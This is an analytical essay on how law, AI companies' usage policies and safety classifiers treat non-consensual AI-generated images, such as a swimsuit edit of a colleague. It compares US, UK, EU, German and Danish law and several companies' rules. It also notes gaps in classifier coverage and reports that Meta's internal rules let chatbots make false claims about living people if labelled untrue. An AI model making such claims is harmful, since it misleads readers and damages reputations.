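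The offences involving minors require an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that they lack the consent and content elements of the adult offences, so it is no defence that the child agreed or that the picture concerned a public matter. The picture must still be an intimate visual depiction. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, the Act fills a gap by covering some intimate images of minors that did not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The maximum prison sentence is two years for publishing images of adults and three for images of minors.

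The Act separately requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the depicted person or an authorised representative, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform therefore doesn't have to find out in advance whether she consented. However, she has to find the picture first, and the duty does not cover her swimsuit picture.

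The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them. Its guidance to businesses, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), mentions civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The agency had already sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026).

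The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying they appeared to lack a process for requesting the removal of images from their platforms. It did not accuse them of violating the Act by generating the images. The Act's new crimes cover publishing images or threatening to publish them. A tool that makes a fake nude and delivers it privately to one customer may fall outside the Act entirely.

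Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people sue those who make or share sexual forgeries of them, with damages of $150,000 or more. The Senate passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the House. It would help victims whom prosecutors ignore and would cover some conduct before publication. But it builds on the same definition of an intimate visual depiction, so the colleague could not use it to sue over the swimsuit edit.

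### The UK definition of an intimate state

English law sets a lower threshold. Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since January 2024, defines showing a person in an "intimate state" to include showing sexual acts, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, and all or part of the person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These body parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public" other than breastfeeding.

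Most bikinis leave part of the breasts or buttocks bare, so the swimsuit edit probably meets the definition. But it probably falls within the exception, because people ordinarily wear bikinis in public. If the user asked for underwear of the same cut, the picture would count as intimate. If a system refused the bikini and the user asked for a wet shirt instead, that picture could count too if the colleague's breasts showed through the shirt.

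A prosecutor could argue that the exception does not apply because people do not ordinarily see a colleague in a bikini at her desk, or because a sexual pose makes the picture show more than beachwear. The defence would reply that the exception concerns the kind of thing shown, regardless of the setting. The defence seems to have the better reading for a plain picture of someone standing in a bikini.

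Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses this definition for a new offence of intentionally creating a purported intimate image of an adult. The offence applies if the person depicted does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that the person consents. Prosecutors need not prove publication, harm or an intention to cause harm, so creating a fake nude can be a crime even if the user never shares it. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, the junior justice minister Davies-Jones (2026) told a parliamentary committee in January that the offence would take effect on 6 February 2026.

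Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes the image and wherever the recipient is. The wording covers requests directed to or available to persons, so prompting an image generator seems to fit the creation offence better.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also requires courts to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a belief in consent was reasonable, including any steps the creator took to find out. Ticking a box that says "she agreed" is unlikely to satisfy a court if the user never spoke to her. The Act gives prosecutors up to three years to bring a case, provided they do so within six months of learning of sufficient evidence, which matters for victims who discover a picture long after its creation.

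A defendant can escape conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review that defence within two years. The offence also excludes edits that add no intimate element to the original photograph, such as brightening a picture that was already nude. Removing clothes from the colleague's staff portrait counts as creation.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It regulates companies that supply AI systems and some that use them. The Act's new Article 5(1)(ba), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It prohibits supplying or using AI systems that generate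 such material without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

A company violates the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards against it. The ban covers the use of a system only by a "deployer" who intends to make the material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional purposes, so a user who makes a fake nude at home usually falls under national criminal law instead.

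According to the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the ban does not affect realistic, partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts. Ordinary swimsuit edits therefore fall outside the ban, and the recitals give clothing try-on applications as an example of what remains legal. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so an edit showing someone in a thong might be banned where one showing a one-piece would not. A "FAKE" label would probably make no difference, since realism here depends on how credible the face, voice or body seems, whatever the context.

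A company whose product is meant to make intimate images should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. For a general image editor, the simplest way to comply is probably to block all realistic nudity of identifiable people, without checking anyone's consent. The safeguards in the recitals include training models to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse. A law that depends on consent can therefore encourage companies to use content filters, but it gives them no reason to filter images of people in swimsuits.

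The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), or a day earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

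The earlier Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing intimate material without consent. Its clause on manipulated material applies when someone makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities and then makes the result accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The clause does not mention intimate parts, so it may not cover some fake nudes, and it seems not to cover the swimsuit edit.

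Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. They also object that the older EU rules rely on victims to find and report the material. The new ban avoids this weakness because authorities can act against a tool before any victim comes forward.

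### Laws without a nudity threshold

The law can protect people from unwanted pictures whether or not the pictures show nudity. Since 1907, Germany has generally required a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays their portrait, with exceptions for contemporary history and artistic purposes. If German courts treat a photorealistic edit as a portrait, sharing the colleague's swimsuit picture without consent would violate this rule, but making it would not.

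The Danish government proposed a similar approach for AI in 2025. Its bill to amend the copyright act would prohibit making realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and the government originally planned for it to begin on 31 March 2026. Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism would generally remain legal. Publishing the swimsuit edit would be unlawful under the bill, but keeping a private copy would not, because the bill covers only distribution.

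The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes a narrower approach by creating an offence of sharing, without consent, a photograph of someone that has or appears to have semen on or next to it. The photograph can be an ordinary staff portrait, so the offence shows that Parliament recognises sexual humiliation without nudity. But the Act does this by adding one more type of content, without changing the definition of an intimate state. Ministers had not brought the offence into force by July 2026.

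### Free-speech objections

The free-speech organisation FIRE argues that existing US law covers many of the images people made with Grok. FIRE's *Did Grok break the law?* cites the federal ban on sexual abuse material involving real children, obscenity law, and civil claims for emotional distress, invasion of privacy, defamation and misappropriation of likeness. AI companies that knowingly give substantial assistance to people making illegal content may also be liable. FIRE warns that broad new laws would discourage lawful expression. It would prefer that public pressure and the threat of lawsuits push Grok's developer, xAI, to improve its safeguards.

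FIRE's list is convincing for sexual images of real children. The laws it cites protect the adult colleague in a swimsuit much less, since the picture is neither child abuse material nor obscene, and most of the torts require deception, wide publicity or commercial use. Her best option might be a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but she would have to prove outrageous conduct and severe distress. FIRE might accept this outcome, because it stresses that the constitution protects much disturbing expression. If so, her protection depends largely on the rules companies choose to adopt.

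Satire is a stronger reason to be cautious about laws based on consent alone, because politicians rarely agree to be ridiculed. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe incest with his mother, because no reasonable reader would take it as fact. A photorealistic picture of a president in a bikini could make a political point in much the same way. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

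Defenders of likeness laws can point to exceptions for satire, such as the one in the Danish proposal, and the colleague's case is far from political speech. But satirists would still have to find out in court whether they qualify. The Take It Down Act covers only forgeries that look authentic, which protects obvious parody but risks excusing a humiliating fake nude that is labelled as fake. The EU instead tests whether the body looks realistic. This avoids that loophole but covers some labelled satire, though only where it shows intimate parts or sexual activity.

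Newsworthiness can defeat even a well-drafted consent rule. After the Daily Mail published intimate pictures of the US congresswoman Katie Hill, a California judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2021, ruling that the pictures concerned her character and fitness for office. The Take It Down Act exempts matters of public concern from its offences involving images of adults, and the Congressional Research Service explains that speech on such matters generally receives greater constitutional protection. The argument is weaker for forgeries because a generated image, unlike a real photograph, is not evidence of the depicted person's misconduct.

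Another worry is that the removal duty might let a false complaint suppress a lawful picture. The Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a picture, threatens penalties if they fail to act and protects them from liability for good-faith removals even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Unlike the US system for copyright notices, it gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting a removal. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove a picture before checking the complaint. Supporters can reply that platforms can restore a wrongly removed picture, whereas a victim cannot recall copies that strangers have saved. That argument seems persuasive for sexual images of private people, but less so when a politician wants to suppress a news photograph.

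An American law against private creation, like the UK offence, would face a serious challenge under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home. The Supreme Court did allow a ban on private possession of child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), largely because of the children it harms. It is harder to say whether an adult's interest in her own likeness could justify a similar exception, and the question raises again the disagreement between Feinberg, Raz and Kirkpatrick over pictures that nobody else sees.

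European legislators have defended their ban mainly as a proportionate restriction on expression, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and increases in nudity or explicitness, and excludes consensual uses. The digital-rights group EDRi agrees that the harms are real but argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's review procedure. EDRi also notes that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal within the EU.

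### Results for the swimsuit edit

The results below assume a photorealistic picture of the adult colleague in an ordinary bikini, which the user made without her consent.

| Law | Content element | Person element | Consent element | Result for the swimsuit edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US obscenity law | Patently offensive sexual conduct | None | None | Not covered |
| US child pornography law | Sexually explicit conduct | A real child, including in morphed pictures | None; a child cannot consent | Not covered; she is an adult |
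| Defamation | False statement of fact | Identifiable person with a damaged reputation | Consent is a defence | Possible if shared as real |
| False light | Highly offensive false portrayal | Identifiable person | Consent is a defence | Possible if widely publicised, in some states |
| Right of publicity | None | Recognisable name or likeness | Permission for commercial use | Covered only if used commercially |
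| Vermont and Illinois laws on real intimate images | Nudity or sexual activity | Identifiable person | No consent to sharing | Not covered |
| Take It Down Act | Listed body parts, sexual fluids or explicit conduct | Identifiable person | No consent to publishing a forgery | Normally not covered, even if published |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Same basic threshold as the Take It Down Act | Identifiable person | No consent | Normally not covered |
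| UK creation offence | Intimate state, including underwear | Apparent photograph of a real adult | No consent or reasonable belief in it | Probably not covered; underwear would be |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Realistic intimate parts or explicit activity | Identifiable person | No explicit consent | Not covered unless intimate parts are exposed |
| EU Directive 2024/1385, manipulated material | Apparent sexually explicit activity | A depicted person at risk of serious harm | No consent | Not covered |
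| German portrait law | None | Recognisable person | No consent to distribution | Probably covered if shared, not if kept private |
| Danish likeness proposal | Realistic digital imitation; no nudity needed | Any person imitated | No consent to publication | Covered if made public, not if kept private |

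## What AI companies' usage policies say

Most of these laws do not cover the swimsuit edit, so the colleague's protection depends largely on what AI companies prohibit. A clause in a usage policy can apply because of what the material shows, because of what the user does or intends, or because the affected person did not agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use clauses of each kind, so their policies are not organised only by content. The policies' weaknesses come mainly from the limits that companies have written into their consent conditions.

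### The policies in 2024

Klyman's count of 127 prohibited uses is based on policies as they stood in April 2024. For each of 30 developers, Klyman searched the terms of service for restrictions on use, then the licence of the developer's main model, then any separate document that either one made binding. Klyman read every policy line by line to build the list of 127 uses, then reread them all to record which uses each policy named. A policy counted as naming a use only if its wording was nearly identical to the list's.

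Of the 127 uses, Anthropic prohibited 69, OpenAI 46 and the search company Perplexity 12. More than 40 concerned material that could be illegal anyway. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies and harm to children in only 21, which Klyman took as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

These numbers don't show how far the policies depended on content. Klyman separates prohibited content from prohibited types of use, such as training a rival model, but counts harassment and privacy violations as content alongside pornography, even though a harassing message may look harmless to everyone except its target. Klyman also recorded whether a policy named a use, but not whether consent would make it acceptable. Google's ban on tracking people without their consent and the research institute AI2's ban on "military surveillance" are both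 categorized as surveillance, although only Google's depends on consent.

OpenAI once had separate policies for content and use cases. It added content guidelines to its rules on use cases in November 2021 and merged the two policies in February 2023.

### Anthropic's shift from content to conduct

Anthropic keeps its old usage policies online. The version that took effect in June 2024 had a section against creating "psychologically or emotionally harmful content", where the current version prohibits "cruel, abusive, or psychologically harmful conduct". Individual clauses also shifted from content to conduct. The old version banned content depicting sexual violence, while the new one bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying it, so a sober account of an assault, prohibited under the old clause, may be allowed under the new one. In 2024 users could not promote a political candidate at all.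 The current section on elections is mostly about deception, such as fabricated endorsements and false information about voting.

The 2024 version had no clause on NCII, which the current policy bans by name. It did ban sexually explicit content, with a list of examples that Anthropic has not changed since: sex acts, fetishes, incest, bestiality and erotic chats. The list does not include nudity, so a fake nude of the colleague standing there matched none of the examples. Anthropic would have had to rely on a broad reading of "sexually explicit" or on its rules against humiliating people and violating their privacy.

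Anthropic has removed a consent condition from one rule and added one to another. In 2024 it prohibited impersonation "without consent or legal right". It has since dropped those words and added an exemption for clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. A comedian can now imitate a senator without asking, but a user cannot deceive an audience by impersonating a chief executive, even if the executive agrees. That seems right if the harm of impersonation falls mainly on the people it fools. Anthropic also used to ban scoring people's trustworthiness outright, and now bans it only when those people have neither received notice nor consented.

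### What triggers each clause

Google last modified its policy in December 2024, and OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Image and video generators are a useful comparison because their users can produce the swimsuit edit directly. Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers video tools, and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* cover an image generator.

Two more video services have almost the same name. Luma AI, Inc. of Palo Alto makes the Dream Machine app and sets out its rules in its *Terms of Service* (2026) and, more briefly, in its *Content Moderation Policy* (2026). Luma AI Ltd. operates a platform at a different web address under its own *Content Policy* (2026). The two companies' rules differ substantially, so it matters which set a user has accepted.

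The table sorts the clauses that bear on absent third parties, with some content rules for comparison.

| Company | Triggered by content | Triggered by the user's act, its aim or its effect | Triggered by lack of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Child sexual abuse material | Harassment, defamation, impersonation | Intimate content, distributing private information, deceptive use of a likeness |
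| Anthropic | Sex acts, fetishes, erotic chats | Humiliation, doxxing, impersonation, misleading information about a person | NCII, tracking, sharing personal information |
| Google | Sexually explicit content | Harassment, insults, undisclosed impersonation | NCII, tracking, some uses of personal data |
| Runway | Explicit content, adult nudity, gore | Harassment, defamation, impersonation | NCII, any use of another person's image, video or audio |
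| Midjourney | Nudity, sexualised imagery, gore | Images of real people that could serve to harass, defame or harm | None |
| Luma AI, Inc. | Pornographic or explicit content | Deceptive deepfakes, harassment, defamation | Collecting personal information |
| Luma AI Ltd. | Graphic violence, child sexual abuse material | Harassment, humiliation | Sexualised depictions, realistic likenesses, uploads of other people's pictures |

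Some clauses are hard to sort. Google's example of explicit content is material created for "pornography or sexual gratification," so whether content counts as explicit depends partly on why the user made it. A swimsuit edit made for gratification might therefore count even though it shows no nudity. NCII appears in the last column because the lack of consent separates it from other intimate imagery.

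The *Content Moderation Policy* of Luma AI, Inc. comes closest to sorting by content alone. Its five guidelines prohibit sexually explicit material, the promotion of violence or self-harm, hateful or offensive material, illegal material, and infringement of copyright or trademarks. None mentions privacy, likeness or consent. A request for a famous cartoon mouse falls under the copyright and trademark guideline, but no guideline specifically covers uploading a colleague's portrait. The longer *Terms of Service* add rules about people that also bind users.

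Meta's separate policy for its openly released models, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, begins by prohibiting users from violating "the law or others' rights". This rule also concerns people more than material.

### Where companies file NCII

Four of these companies ban non-consensual intimate material, each under a different heading. OpenAI lists it with sexual violence under "Protect people". Anthropic puts it under cruel and abusive conduct, well away from the ban on sexually explicit content. Google lists it under dangerous or illegal activities, between violent extremism and self-harm. Runway includes it under explicit content and nudity.

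The heading makes no difference to an obvious case, since a fake nude of the colleague breaks all four policies. It could matter for the swimsuit edit, because none of the four companies defines "intimate", and a reviewer deciding what the word covers will probably look at the rules around it. Among Runway's rules on nudity, it most naturally means nude or sexual. Under Google's heading, a reviewer might consult the law, which in the United States and the United Kingdom would usually exclude an ordinary bikini. Under Anthropic's heading, a reviewer might ask whether the picture degrades the colleague, which it may well do.

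The heading supports only limited conclusions, because Google does not treat it as fixed. Google's help page on enforcing the policy groups NCII with privacy violations.

The scope of a ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) probably depends more on the neighbouring rules than on the heading it appears under. Runway bans all adult nudity, including nudes that users make of themselves, so its NCII ban adds almost nothing for nude pictures. The ban could add something for pictures of people in underwear, which Runway restricts only "in some cases". OpenAI's policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults, so consent alone can determine whether a nude of an adult is allowed under the policy, although OpenAI's image filters usually block sexual pictures anyway.

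The policies also differ in which acts they prohibit. Runway prohibits attempts to create or modify NCII. Anthropic also prohibits distributing it, threatening to share it and making tools designed to produce it. A man would break Anthropic's rule by asking a chatbot to word a message threatening to send his former partner's nude photographs to her employer, or by asking it for the code of a nudification app. A filter that looked only for sexual images would miss both requests, because neither output would contain one.

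Luma AI Ltd. defines NCII more broadly. It bans depicting any real person "in a sexualised context" without explicit, freely given and documented consent, and lists simulated intimate acts only as an example. A picture of someone in a bikini striking a suggestive pose would surely qualify, and a plain bikini picture might. Midjourney prohibits sexualised imagery for everybody and threatens "especially strict action" over sexualised images of real people. It makes no exception for people who consent.

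### The limits on consent conditions

OpenAI's likeness clause does not cover openly labelled fakes, such as the swimsuit edit stamped "FAKE". An earlier version of the policy had the same gap because it used the same words.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) largely closes that gap by forbidding users to reproduce anyone's likeness with the image and video features "without express consent and all necessary rights". The clause has no exception for obvious fakes, so the stamped picture breaks it. The terms also prevail over the user's main agreement with OpenAI if the two conflict. However, OpenAI defines these features by the models' ability to accept images and videos as inputs, so a user who typed a film star's name without uploading anything could argue that the clause did not apply. The colleague isn't famous, so a user would almost certainly have to upload a picture of her to get a recognisable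 likeness.

Read literally, such a broad clause forbids brightening a holiday photograph unless every friend in it has expressly agreed. Runway's ban on using another person's image, video or audio without permission is just as broad. Many harmless users must be breaking these rules, so although the company has grounds to act against the person who edits the colleague's picture, nobody can tell from the rules how often it will.

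Google's policy is narrower. Its privacy clause gives the example of using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", which wouldn't cover the swimsuit edit if the law doesn't require consent for it. The policy has no general clause on likeness. But the enforcement page where Google groups NCII with privacy describes a check that the policy doesn't mention. There, Google describes looking for attempts to use someone's image without consent, with no reference to what the law requires.

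Google also says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. As written, this applies to every clause, including those on consent. Google could therefore allow a documentary maker to recreate a minister's secret meeting without the minister's permission. It can also weigh an absent person's refusal against benefits to other people without giving that person a say.

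Luma AI, Inc. requires users to publicly identify an output as AI-generated if it resembles a person, whereas other companies require permission. A user who shares the stamped swimsuit edit therefore complies with Luma's only rule written specifically for pictures of people. Anyone who uploads a photograph also grants the people in it a permanent licence to copy and share it for personal use. This licence lets the colleague post her own staff portrait but doesn't allow her to stop the edit.

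These terms address consent indirectly, through the user's promise to have obtained all necessary consents and not to violate anyone's privacy or publicity rights. That promise depends on rights the law already recognises, so it has the same gaps as the torts. It also protects the company more than the colleague, because the user must cover the company's costs if the colleague sues over the picture.

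### Fakes that are openly labelled

If a label exempts a picture from a rule about likeness, another clause might still cover it. Bans on impersonation and deception usually won't, because the label removes the deception. Defamation clauses won't either if every viewer understands that the colleague never posed. Privacy clauses are hard to apply because the invented body reveals no fact about her.

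Harassment clauses are more likely to apply, because colleagues can laugh at a picture they know is fake. Google bans harassment, bullying and "the insulting of others", and Anthropic bans shaming and humiliating individuals, so sending the stamped picture round the office would break both policies. One Luma AI, Inc. clause protects only "any other user" from harassment, which excludes the colleague unless she has an account, but another bans bullying and harassment without that restriction.

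These clauses are weaker if the user keeps the picture private. Runway prohibits creating content "with the aim of" harassing or abusing someone, and a user who wants the picture for himself can say he had no such aim. Midjourney instead prohibits imagery of real people that "could be used to" harass or harm them. That test depends on what somebody might do with the picture, so even a private copy can fail it. It would also prohibit many innocent portraits if Midjourney applied it strictly.

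A labelled swimsuit edit of a colleague's picture that stays on one phone would probably break the rules of OpenAI, Runway and Luma AI Ltd., because all three require her consent to use the picture. It would break Midjourney's rules if it is sexualised. The clearest gap in the written rules is that, under the policies of Anthropic, Google and Luma AI, Inc., whether the edit is allowed depends on disputed readings of words such as "intimate" and "explicit", or on a privacy law that may not apply.

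Meta's internal standards, which governed its chatbots rather than their users, treated a label as a remedy for false text as well. According to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the chatbots could make a false claim about a living person if they added that it was untrue. But a reader can copy the claim and leave out the disclaimer, just as a user can crop a stamp out of a picture.

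### Six harms compared

The next table applies the rules to six cases in which nobody affected has agreed: an image edited to show the colleague nude, a piece mocking a classmate's stammer, a home address collected and posted to attract harassers, a labelled clone of a living person's voice, a labelled realistic video of a dead actor, and a made-up claim, presented as true, that a man was fired for theft. Each cell shows what triggers the most relevant clause. "Act" includes the act's aim and effect.

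| Company | Nude edit | Mockery | Doxxing | Labelled voice clone | Labelled video of a dead person | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consent | Act | Consent | Consent | Unclear | Act |
| Anthropic | Consent | Act | Act | Unclear | Probably allowed | Act |
| Google | Consent | Act | Act | Unclear | Probably allowed | Act |
| Runway | Content and consent | Act | Act | Consent | Unclear | Act |
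| Midjourney | Content | Act | Act | No rule on voices | Act, if harmful | Act |
| Luma AI, Inc. | Content | Act | Act | Unclear | Unclear | Act |
| Luma AI Ltd. | Consent | Act | Act | Consent | Unclear | Consent, if in a fake video |

Content is a trigger in only three of the 42 cells, all in the column for nude edits. Someone who looked only at how companies treat nudity could easily conclude that they sort everything by content.

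What a doxxing rule prohibits can depend heavily on what triggers it. OpenAI prohibits distributing people's private information without their authorisation. Anthropic's doxxing clause depends on purpose, and prohibits identifying or locating people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A woman who uses an old username to find a lost cousin doesn't break Anthropic's clause, because she has no such purpose. If she carelessly posts the cousin's address online, she breaks OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's doxxing clause, though she may break Anthropic's separate rule against violating privacy law. Anupam Datta's suggestion that privacy depends partly on how people use information fits Anthropic's clause better than OpenAI's rule.

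OpenAI's protection for voices also comes from its *Service terms*. Customers who use the Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and even then may not reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. Google's policy does not treat a clearly labelled clone as deceptive impersonation, so the person whose voice was cloned would have to rely on the clause about biometrics and legally required consent.

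All of these policies are hard to apply to dead people, who cannot consent, because the companies don't explain whether relatives can consent for them. Google is the only company whose impersonation rule mentions the dead. The rule covers individuals "living or dead", but only when the user hides the impersonation in order to deceive. OpenAI's requirement of "all necessary rights" may mean that users need permission from an actor's estate where the law gives estates rights over likenesses.

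OpenAI faced this problem with its video app Sora. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the actor Bryan Cranston objected after users made deepfakes of him without his consent. The families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. also complained. In response to Cranston, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies on protecting voices and likenesses. OpenAI's opt-in rule covered only living people, so it did not protect Williams, Carlin or King.

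Consent is irrelevant to false claims, and most of the policies don't mention it in their rules on them. OpenAI and Runway name defamation, and Anthropic bans misleading information about a person. In 2024 Anthropic's rule applied to users who "create and disseminate" such information. It now applies to those who create or disseminate it, so a user can break the rule even if no one else has read the information. Google doesn't name defamation and would have to rely on its bans on deception, insults or violating other people's rights.

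### What the texts leave open about enforcement

A policy gives a company grounds to stop a request, but it doesn't show how often the company does so. A long list of prohibitions may reflect weak enforcement. Klyman found that developers of openly released models prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for other developers. One explanation Klyman offers is that developers who cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model lose little by banning more. Klyman also found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies.

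Some companies warn that their filters don't fully match their rules. Midjourney tells users that an input it hasn't blocked is not necessarily allowed, and Luma AI Ltd. gives a similar warning. Anthropic states in its policy that inputs the rules allow may also be blocked. One therefore can't infer from a consent clause that a classifier checks for missing consent, or from a content filter that the policy ignores consent.

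Consent clauses are especially hard to judge from their wording. Luma AI Ltd. requires "documented" consent for sexualised depictions, but its rules describe no step at which a user must submit the document, and every user just promises to have the necessary permissions. None of the consent clauses in these policies describes a company contacting the person in the picture.

A few passages suggest companies' priorities. Runway prioritises reports about child safety, so an adult's complaint may have to wait. Luma AI, Inc. warns that it will block accounts that repeatedly trigger its adult content filter, but mentions no comparable consequence for repeatedly uploading other people's faces. It also says it has no obligation to monitor what users make, and it decides "in its sole discretion" whether to remove an output after a complaint.

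Private exceptions are even harder to see. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of its restrictions, and Anthropic can adjust its own in contracts with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. A person under surveillance can't tell from the public policy whether its ban on tracking applies to the agency tracking them. Even a rule that applies to everyone may go unenforced. xAI had a usage policy in January 2026, when people were using Grok to undress women in images.

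## What safety classifiers detect and how they have been tested

Companies enforce their usage policies partly with safety classifiers. A classifier can enforce a rule requiring a colleague's consent only if it receives some evidence about whether she agreed. Public documentation for several classifiers suggests that they usually receive none.

### What a classifier receives and returns

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes the moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text, images or both in 13 categories. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the model's confidence that the input belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and close to 0 for sexual content. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

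Llama Guard 4 is a classifier that developers can download and run themselves. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it receives a list of categories and a conversation, which can include pictures. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and the codes of any violated categories. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and a written policy and returns the probability that the image violates the policy.

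None of these inputs has a field for the depicted person's identity, her relationship to the user or her consent, so the classifier receives those facts only if somebody has typed them. If the user wrote that the woman is a colleague, Llama Guard 4 would receive that remark, because Meta tells developers to include the user's message even when checking the chatbot's reply. ShieldGemma 2 would normally receive only the picture and the policy.

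Meta adds that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify pictures without text and does not support AI-generated pictures. A developer could use it to check the colleague's staff portrait together with the request for a swimsuit, but should not rely on it to check the finished edit.

### Four category lists

AILuminate is a benchmark that tests chatbots rather than filtering them, but its hazard taxonomy (a list of categories of unsafe material) has been influential. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy's 12 categories for the industry association MLCommons. In the official test, a chatbot receives 1,000 prompts per category, and a group of AI models judges whether each response violates the category definitions. Meta based Llama Guard 4's categories on the MLCommons taxonomy.

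| System | Privacy | Defamation | Harassment | NCII | Consent in any definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No | No | Yes, in text only | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Yes | Sexual harassment, threats and intimidation | Not named | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| AILuminate | Yes | Yes | Sexual harassment, threats and psychological abuse | Sharing only | Yes |

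ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images, has the shortest list of categories, covering only sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. According to Google's *ShieldGemma* page, the earlier version for text also covered harassment "targeting another individual". OpenAI's endpoint covers harassment, but an image submitted without text always scores 0 in that category, however humiliating it is. The endpoint also has no category for a stranger's home address.

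OpenAI evidently checks for more than this public list covers. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of whether models refuse requests in the categories "personal-data" and "sexual/exploitative", neither of which the endpoint offers. So a category's absence from the endpoint doesn't prove that ChatGPT lacks a check for it, but it does affect outside developers who use the endpoint as their only filter.

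Of the four, only AILuminate names NCII. Its definition of sex-related crimes includes "nonconsensual sharing of sexually intimate content", and a chatbot fails if it enables, encourages or endorses that. The wording covers helping a man distribute intimate photographs of his former partner but does not mention making fake ones. Llama Guard 4's category for sex-related crimes does not list nonconsensual sharing. It does include "visual" sexual harassment, according to the copy of Meta's model card in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which on a generous reading might cover the swimsuit edit.

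A category can also cover a harm that a classifier cannot identify from the input alone. AILuminate and Llama Guard 4 both define defamation as a verifiably false claim that is likely to injure a living person's reputation. Applying that definition to "he was dismissed for theft" requires information about why the man lost his job. Meta acknowledges in its model card that detecting defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where defamation is a major concern.

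AILuminate's privacy category has a similar difficulty. It allows responses to include publicly available information about someone, but not sensitive, non-public information that could endanger them, such as a home address. It is unclear how an evaluator should treat a home address from a public register. The definition does not depend on why the user wants the address, although the response evaluators can use the prompt as evidence of intent.

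When a prompt or response is truly ambiguous, AILuminate's guidance tells human annotators to assume benign intent. This avoids failing chatbots for harmless answers, but it also means that annotators will usually give the user the benefit of the doubt when consent isn't mentioned. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges that the test is limited to hazards arising directly from the content of a single response. MLCommons has since added a test with prompts that combine text and images, but the systems it examines still answer in text. A good AILuminate grade therefore doesn't show whether an image editor would turn a photo of a colleague into a nude.

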